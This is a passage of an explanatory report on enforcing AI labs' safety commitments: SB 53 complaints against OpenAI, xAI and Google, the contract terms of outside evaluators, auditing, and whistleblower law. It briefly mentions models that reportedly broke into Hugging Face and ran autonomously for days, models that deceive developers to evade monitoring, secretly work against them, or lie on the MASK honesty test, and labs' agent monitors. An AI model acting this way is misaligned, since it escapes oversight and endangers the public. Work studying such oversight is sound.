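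If OpenAI sincerely misread its own framework, that would help it with only part of the complaint. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher notes that the system card's introduction promised to activate the safeguards associated with the High rating. OpenAI acknowledged the doubt about misalignment safeguards only much later in the document. If the introduction was misleading, SB 53 could still excuse it as a reasonable statement made in good faith, but the statute has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

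### What happened after the complaint

By early December 2026, neither California's attorney general nor any other authority had announced a decision or finding on the complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, or even confirm or deny that one existed. The lawsuit he filed in November is about other incidents and relies on other laws.

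OpenAI has since changed which document California can enforce, though this does not affect whether it complied in February. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to severe risks. The new document's second tier of cyber capability closely matches the old High threshold, but OpenAI lists no safeguards beside the tiers and promises only "appropriate" ones. Anyone repeating the February complaint about a newer model would therefore have trouble finding a specific commitment to cite. The new document does contain some promises that outsiders can check, such as the risk tiers that the Midas Project found missing in September.

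The models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Johnston's argument was strong because it relied on OpenAI's own reading of the framework. It has less bearing on the original complaint, since the July models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex.

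The July attack also raised the bigger question of whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston thought that at least one of them had. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this but promised a technical report. Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One route to a Critical rating requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough.

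OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that preliminary evidence suggested the company's upcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. These monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity, which its monitors could not do in February. OpenAI has adopted at least part of what its critics wanted, but it attributes the urgency to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, so the complaint may have had little to do with the change.

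### Grok Code Fast 1 and Deep Think

Even a numerical limit may not prevent this kind of argument. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a safety framework in which it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had scored 71.9%. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reports that AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, spotted the mismatch in xAI's own documents.

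xAI answered that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding models do. The reply is persuasive as an argument about safety. But the case really turns on whether xAI had written an exception for coding models into its framework before it needed one, and Gallagher's account mentions none. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not have penalised xAI under it in any case. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, that scored 49%.

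Google's case was about whether an update was big enough to require new tests. Its framework promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz complained that Google had released it without any discussion of safety.

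When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Gallagher reports that after a follow-up question, Google added that further safety evaluations had supported the launch. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate safety report for it. The Midas Project suspects that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

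The suspicion is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. One score is for a special mode and the other is for an ordinary model, so some of the gap may come from the mode itself. Google's second answer may also be true. If it is, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the update, and the remaining complaint would be that it published nothing about the results.

### Why these disputes stay open

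Loose wording is the most obvious difficulty, but the xAI case suggests that tighter wording only partly solves it. Nobody disputed the limit or the score, yet xAI could still argue about which models the limit covered. The invented lab that promised an outside test of "every new model" could similarly argue that its March release was an update and not a new model, or that a consultant's two-day review counted as an outside test. A lab can't define every word in advance, but it could publish its interpretation before a release, when it doesn't yet know which reading it will need.

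Outsiders also lack the evidence. Google knows which model Deep Think ran on, and one internal document could probably settle that question. The question about GPT-5.3-Codex is harder, because an inspector with full access to OpenAI's records would still have found no reliable test of long-range autonomy. Without such a test, someone has to make a judgement, and the Preparedness Framework leaves it to OpenAI. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

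A lab can judge itself honestly and still lean towards the convenient answer. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a costly slowdown. Karnofsky also said he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders cannot easily check whether he is right.

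Each of the three complaints also began with something the company had published: OpenAI's rating, xAI's MASK score and Google's benchmark result. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI violated SB 53, worries that enforcement would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them. A lab that promised and disclosed less would have been harder to catch. The duty to publish safety reports only partly solves this problem, because labs still choose much of what goes into them.

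### Scoring every company against the same list

Complaints concern individual cases, often at companies that watchdogs already follow closely. Wang and colleagues studied the 2023 White House pledges more systematically. They copied their indicators word for word from the pledges and made 480 scoring decisions across the 16 companies. Two of the researchers independently scored each company one or zero on each indicator, with a supporting quotation, and the whole team discussed any disagreement.

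Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%) came closest to OpenAI's 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) The best average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-made audio and images. Many companies earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models.

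Because only public evidence counted, a company with excellent but secret security could score zero for it. Companies can also score too highly. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct, and a high score doesn't prove that a company kept its commitments.

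The two scorers gave different initial answers in 117 of the 480 cases, or about 24%, which may be the most relevant result for disputes like OpenAI's. Neither scorer had a product to launch, and both worked from public documents. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause. If neutral readers differ this often, we should expect a lab and its critics to disagree sometimes even when both are honest.

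The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades labs more broadly on the quality of their safety practices. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C and xAI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A score that measured only compliance would not reflect this, because a lab that weakens a commitment and then keeps the weaker version has complied.

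### What a complaint achieves

Nobody has to answer a watchdog or a member of the public. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to investigate a complaint or inform the complainant of the outcome. OpenAI, xAI and Google responded to their critics voluntarily and chose how much to say.

A complaint can still be worth making because it gives the attorney general a case that his staff might not have found in a long technical document, and it can make a lab commit to an interpretation. After OpenAI said in February that the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, Johnston could hold it to that position in July. Google gave its second, fuller answer about Deep Think only because the Midas Project asked again.

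The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also came early enough for OpenAI to act on it. The company could have restricted the model's internal use while it built better monitoring, but it had little financial reason to. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. Mowshowitz wrote that if fines were the only concern, he would not have delayed the release by even a day.

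OpenAI's staff are in a slightly better position than outsiders. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation, and OpenAI promises to track the report, investigate it appropriately and take corrective action if the report proves true. The framework makes no such promise to outsiders.

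## Can outside auditors object?

An outside auditor can see much of what the Midas Project had to guess at, such as internal test results, monitoring records and sometimes the training process. In return, the auditor signs a contract that controls what it may examine, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. If the auditor finds that the lab has departed from its commitments, its power to object depends mostly on that contract.

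Statutes currently give outside auditors little help. SB 53 requires large labs to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but gives those third parties no right to inspect anything. It protects some of a lab's employees from retaliation, but not outside evaluators. In Europe, the Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code does not specify what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

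### How an evaluator objects

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, using some non-public material, and objected that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

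METR published its original review together with an updated one, which covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is a good result for an objector with no legal power, because METR named specific faults while Anthropic could still correct them, and readers could compare the two reviews.

A lab can also keep the right to block an outside review. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. But even if a lab never uses its veto, an evaluator may still soften its criticism to avoid one. If a lab does block a review, the public may never hear of it, so outsiders who see three mildly critical reviews on a lab's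 website can't tell whether the lab blocked two harsher ones.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by disclosing the terms they worked under. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote private reports for the companies, and each company then approved the non-public information METR could release. METR told readers that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

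### What the newer contracts allow

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, whose job would include checking whether the company kept its safety commitments. On 15 October Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which named METR as the first evaluator to get this access. The company is developing three tiers of evaluator, with more access and freer publication at the higher tiers.

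OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had already carried out a three-week pilot at OpenAI in July and August.

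The table compares the terms. A dash means that public accounts leave the term unclear.

| Evaluator | Access | Contact with staff | Lab's veto | Redaction by lab | Right to disclose redactions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow questions | – | Yes | Possible through the veto | – | Until Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | – | No | Yes | Yes, and may dispute them | – |
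| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No | Yes | Yes, and may dispute them | Assessment for October came out on 5 November |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Selected models, data and records for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves | No | Confidential information | Yes, including the effect on conclusions | OpenAI may request one |
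| OpenAI: METR | Models and records from one training run | – | No | Confidential information | – | OpenAI may request one |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Only for results on internal-only models | Non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affect conclusions | OpenAI may request one |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | – | Confidential information | – | OpenAI may request one |
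| OpenAI: METR and Redwood pilot | Internal code and documents for three weeks | Some technical staff | Public version limited to a broad summary | Sensitive information | No | Summary came out 72 days after the work ended |

The pilot's terms left evaluators the least room to object publicly. The evaluators found flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its models and gave the company a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and could not independently disclose its redactions. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

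Anthropic's agreement with METR looks much better on paper. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but can require "narrowly defined" redactions. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the withheld information.

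Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first sign of how this works in practice. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

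A right to redact anything non-public is broad. This assessment may have had its own terms, or the categories Anthropic announced may be broader than they sounded. Either way, readers had to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. METR did at least list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which the terms of the OpenAI pilot would not have allowed.

Redactions should do less damage to an objection about a broken commitment than to a judgment about how much AI is speeding up a lab's research. Readers need a lot of evidence, most of it commercially sensitive, to assess the speedup, but they need only one sentence to understand that a lab skipped a promised test. A lab would struggle to justify removing that sentence as protection against competitors.

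### Talking to staff

An auditor may not know which document to ask for until an employee mentions it, so whether the auditor finds a departure can depend on the rules on contact with staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI is more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it difficult for a worried employee to approach Apollo in confidence. Apollo also can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it (OpenAI calls this an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

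A reasonable argument for attestation is that employees misremember things, and a remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public accusation. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo can partly counter this by disclosing that OpenAI declined and explaining how the refusal limits its conclusions. A few such disclosures would make readers suspicious, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions publicly an essential part of the pilot.

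Transluce can object by a different route. It can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Giving the committee those findings may be the most useful term in any of OpenAI's agreements, since the committee can press executives to act on evidence that the public will never see.

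### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators employee-like access. The November agreements fall well short of that promise. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

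Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for choosing which staff Apollo may speak to and for giving different assessors very different terms. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

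Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo, for example, will investigate whether training rewarded a model for undermining its safeguards. Nobody has asked it to check whether OpenAI skipped a promised test, though it might notice this during its investigation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

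It makes sense to start with a pilot, and OpenAI still has time to do what Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. But the lack of standards doesn't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic had none either and had already given METR more access. If OpenAI treats the November terms as fulfilling Altman's promise, it will have departed from a public safety commitment. The evaluators could say so, but a post on social media gives them no contractual right to better access.

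### What METR asked for

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for evaluators at any lab. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators could disclose redactions and limits on their access. For experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That access would include training code and the tools the company uses to run simulations.

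OpenAI did not agree to everything METR asked for. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessment with METR was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example.

Private interviews would probably help most in uncovering departures, because an employee could mention a skipped test without her employer knowing it was her. Timely publication would help the public learn of a departure while the lab could still correct it. Even a lab that accepted every proposal would still be free to reject an objection and release the model.

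Better terms would not make METR fully independent either. Before Anthropic published the details, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR's social ties to the labs are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. Transluce goes further by accepting no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

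A lab's control over the next contract matters more than friendships or money. Labs choose their evaluators, so an auditor that objects loudly may soon lose its access. It can still object, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report did not prevent it from getting much deeper access in October. But METR is well known, so a lab that dropped it would attract attention, and a smaller evaluator has less of this protection.

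### The missing outside test

The auditor in the running example learns of the missing test from the lab's own safety report, a week after release. Confidentiality is a small obstacle because the promise and the evidence that the lab broke it are both public. Unless its contract forbids criticism of the lab, the auditor can publish an objection the same day. The objection will carry more weight than an ordinary blog post, but the lab has no more duty to answer it than to answer one from the Midas Project.

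The contract matters much more if the auditor finds out before release. Suppose the auditor has a team inside the lab, and on 22 February, a week before release, the safety researcher tells a member of that team that the lab plans to launch without an outside test.

Under Apollo's terms, if the researcher was not on the approved list, the auditor would have to involve the lab before discussing her concern in any depth. The auditor could publish what she said only if the lab confirmed it or the auditor could verify it independently, perhaps by finding the launch plan in the records it was free to examine.

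Under Transluce's terms, the auditor could not publish results about a model that only the lab was using. That restriction would end with the release on 1 March, after the best chance to object had passed. The auditor could object earlier if the lab let it use Transluce's escalation route for broken promises as well as for disputes about the terms themselves. It could then raise the missing test with its contact at the lab on 22 February, and after that with executives and a board committee. If the objection reached the committee within the week, the committee could ask executives why they were about to break a published promise. This would be a contemporaneous objection in the full sense, even though no one else outside the lab would hear of it.

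Under the terms Anthropic has announced for METR, the auditor could write publicly about the lab's practices without the lab's approval. The lab might redact details of the unreleased model, and the auditor could then dispute the redaction. An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier would need permission to publish anything. If the lab had used the OpenAI pilot's terms and taken as long to release a summary, readers would have seen the summary on about 5 May, and it might not have mentioned the test.

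The auditor could also write to California's attorney general. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law is immune from liability under trade secret law. That protection is broad enough to include someone who works for an outside evaluator. It is less clear that it would defeat a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and it does nothing to stop the lab from ending the contract. (Whether the auditor would lose any claim of its own by staying silent depends on separate rules about waiver and delay.)

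### The White House Accord

Six companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have outside auditors. The accord could make outside auditing more common, but it gives auditors no legal power. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links its November agreements to this promise and describes the accord as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be right that the agreements satisfy the accord. If so, a company can satisfy the accord without asking anyone to check whether it has followed its own framework.

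On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A lab may therefore hire its auditor a month before anyone has settled the standards that the auditor would presumably apply.

Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor cannot go to court if a signatory misses a date or refuses to hand over a document. The government could embarrass the company or treat it less favourably, and a company with business in Washington might take that seriously. But the government would decide whether to pursue the auditor's objection. For an auditor who finds on 22 February that a launch plan lacks a promised test, the accord is useful mainly if its duties also appear in the auditor's contract.

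### The yearly audit in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require a yearly audit by an independent outside body. The auditor will check whether the lab has followed its framework and must report material deviations. "Material" should exclude trivial lapses. An evaluation finished three days late might not count, but releasing a model without the outside test that the lab had promised for every new model almost certainly would.

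Mowshowitz found this job missing from OpenAI's four agreements. The auditor would also have to answer some questions left open in disputes between labs and watchdogs. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, an Illinois auditor would have had to decide, as a neutral reader, whether the disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for a model without long-range autonomy.

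Each lab writes the framework it is audited against, so the audit tests procedure more than safety. For example, one lab might promise outside tests and skip one of them, while another promises none and runs none. Even if their models were equally dangerous, the auditor would report a material deviation at the first lab, which was more careful, and could give the second a clean report. A customer who read only the audit results would wrongly conclude that the second lab had tested its models better.

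A yearly audit is also slow. If the invented lab repeated its untested release on 1 March 2028, an auditor examining the whole calendar year could not finish for at least ten months. The audit could still influence the lab before the release, because an executive who knows that an outsider will review the records the following January has a reason to commission the test in February. If the attorney general obtained the audit report, it would also supply much of the evidence for a penalty.

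### What financial auditors and bank examiners can do

A company also chooses and pays its financial auditor, but US law gives that auditor duties that the client can't remove by contract. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, a public company's auditor who learns of a possible illegal act must assess whether it likely occurred. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must inform management and make sure the board's audit committee knows.

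The auditor must report its conclusions to the full board if the act has a material effect on the financial statements, the company fails to take appropriate action, and that failure would justify a departure from the standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over the conclusions in that report.

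Suppose a similar rule applied to AI auditors in the running example. The auditor tells the invented lab's managers about the missing test on Monday 22 February, finds them unwilling to act, and reports to the board on Wednesday. The lab then has until Thursday to notify the regulator. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by Friday, before the model goes on sale the following Monday. The regulator would still need some power to intervene, but it would know about the departure seven months earlier than the attorney general does in the original example.

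Section 10A itself would rarely require an auditor to report an AI lab to the SEC, even if the lab's shares were publicly traded. A financial auditor who found a likely violation of SB 53 might have to raise it with management. But a penalty of at most $1 million would be immaterial to the accounts of a company worth hundreds of billions, so the duty to report to the SEC would probably never arise.

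Financial auditors can also contradict a client after they part. Under Item 4.01 of the SEC's Form 8-K, a public company must announce within four business days that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed. It must also disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. The company must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and must file that letter publicly.

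An auditor's public objection can do great damage to a company before anyone knows whether the objection is justified. In October 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a server manufacturer, saying it could no longer rely on what the company's management and audit committee told it. Super Micro had to disclose the resignation, and its shares fell by about a third in a day. A special committee appointed by the company later found no evidence of fraud by management.

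No equivalent rule covers AI evaluators. If a lab let an evaluator's contract expire after a dispute about a missing test, it could say nothing, or thank the evaluator publicly without mentioning the dispute. The evaluator could reply only as far as its confidentiality terms allowed. A rule modelled on Item 4.01 would be fairly easy to adopt, and it would help with auditors' fear of losing the next contract, because a lab would have to disclose publicly that it had dropped a critic.

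Anthropic prefers to compare METR's team with the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both work on site and have day-to-day access, but bank examiners work for the government. A bank cannot choose friendlier examiners or end their access, and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR has none of this authority. It does have one advantage, which is that it can publish its findings, while examiners must generally keep theirs confidential.

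Outside auditors may also have too few people and too little time to review everything. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some things unreviewed. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack were also short of time. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, and they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents whose judgement was significantly worse than their own.

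### What deeper auditing would require

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes a problem that more auditors would not solve. Financial auditors check structured accounts against established standards. AI companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Her argument is strongest for broad claims such as "this model is safe", because an auditor can already verify narrower ones, such as that a lab ran a promised test or published a report on time.

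Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditor. The paper suggests the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. To reach higher levels, auditors need more non-public information and must rely less on what the company tells them. They also have to examine how the organisation works, since a model's test scores won't reveal that managers ignored a safety rule.

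Transluce's six-week pilot, in which OpenAI decides on each request for more access, probably belongs near the bottom of this scale. METR's position at Anthropic seems stronger because its access is ongoing and closer to an employee's. Neither arrangement would reliably catch a lab determined to hide something.

In the running example, an auditor who saw only material the lab selected might never receive the launch plan. An auditor with continuous access to release decisions could find the plan on 22 February without waiting for the researcher to speak up. But under a contract like Transluce's, even that auditor could object only inside the lab until the model was on sale.

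## What protects employees who object?

The safety researcher in the running example learns of the missing test two weeks before the auditor does, and several laws may protect her if she speaks up. Most private employment in California is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no statute or contract forbids. Each whistleblower law covers only certain people who report certain problems to certain recipients. If none of them covers her report, the lab can usually fire her for it, even if she was right about the test.

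### The 2024 agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help.

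That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Among other things, they asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

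California has since met part of these demands. Labs there can't use a contract to stop their risk staff from telling the attorney general that the lab has broken its safety framework. SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large lab to break its framework, so employees now have more illegal conduct to report. But California does not protect employees who report to an independent organisation, which became important when OpenAI fired three researchers in 2026.

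### Who and what SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the law, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition of a covered employee clearly includes a researcher who tests models for deception and excludes a salesperson. An engineer who maintains the isolated environments used for testing might have to argue that they are covered.

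The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, safety reports, incident reports or misleading statements. She can be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable given what she knew.

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, academics or outside evaluators. The lab must tell covered employees about these rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing every year.

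If the lab punishes an employee after she reports a concern, she must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The lab must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. While the case continues, a judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstating her, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant relief, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

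SB 53's wording is awkward for someone who objects early. The researcher sees the launch plan on 22 February, but the lab does not break its framework until 1 March, so when she sees the plan she can't easily claim that the lab "has violated" the rule about following it. She could argue that the lab is already misleading the public, because its website still promises a test that its managers have decided to skip. That is a decent argument, but she would risk her job by relying on it.

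### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires large labs to provide an anonymous internal channel, which a covered employee can use if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger or violation of the kinds above. The lab must update her every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

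To send these updates, a lab needs a way to reach a person it can't identify, such as a web portal with a case number. Even then, the person may not stay anonymous. If only six people have seen the launch plan, the researcher's managers can probably guess who made the report.

The channel is also slow. If the researcher uses it on 22 February, her first update is due around 22 March, three weeks after the release, and the directors might not see her report until May. The lab could act sooner, but SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and doesn't require the lab to fix any problems it finds. With the release a week away, she would do better to tell a senior manager directly, although she would give up her anonymity.

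The duty to provide this channel is in a separate part of the statute, which the attorney general's penalty does not cover, but an employee could sue over a missing channel. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed, so reports made only inside the lab would not appear.

### Does SB 53 protect too few people?

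Critics of SB 53 object that it protects only staff who work on risk and that its danger threshold is too high. Many people outside a safety team could notice a lab departing from its commitments, including engineers, lawyers and product managers. An employee who foresees ten deaths can't rely on the danger test, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The threshold also excludes some subjects entirely. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, SB 53's danger test would probably not have covered her concerns.

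California already had a broader law, which is the best reply to the critics. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal law or regulation. She may report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. This applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, and even if her employer only believes she has reported something or might.

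SB 53 expressly leaves section 1102.5 intact, including for employees outside the risk team who report violations of SB 53. A product manager who discovers that the lab broke its framework can therefore report it to the attorney general without showing that anyone is in danger. If the lab retaliates, section 1102.5 lets the employee seek damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 as well as a court order, which is more than SB 53 offers. The burden of proof is the same under both laws.

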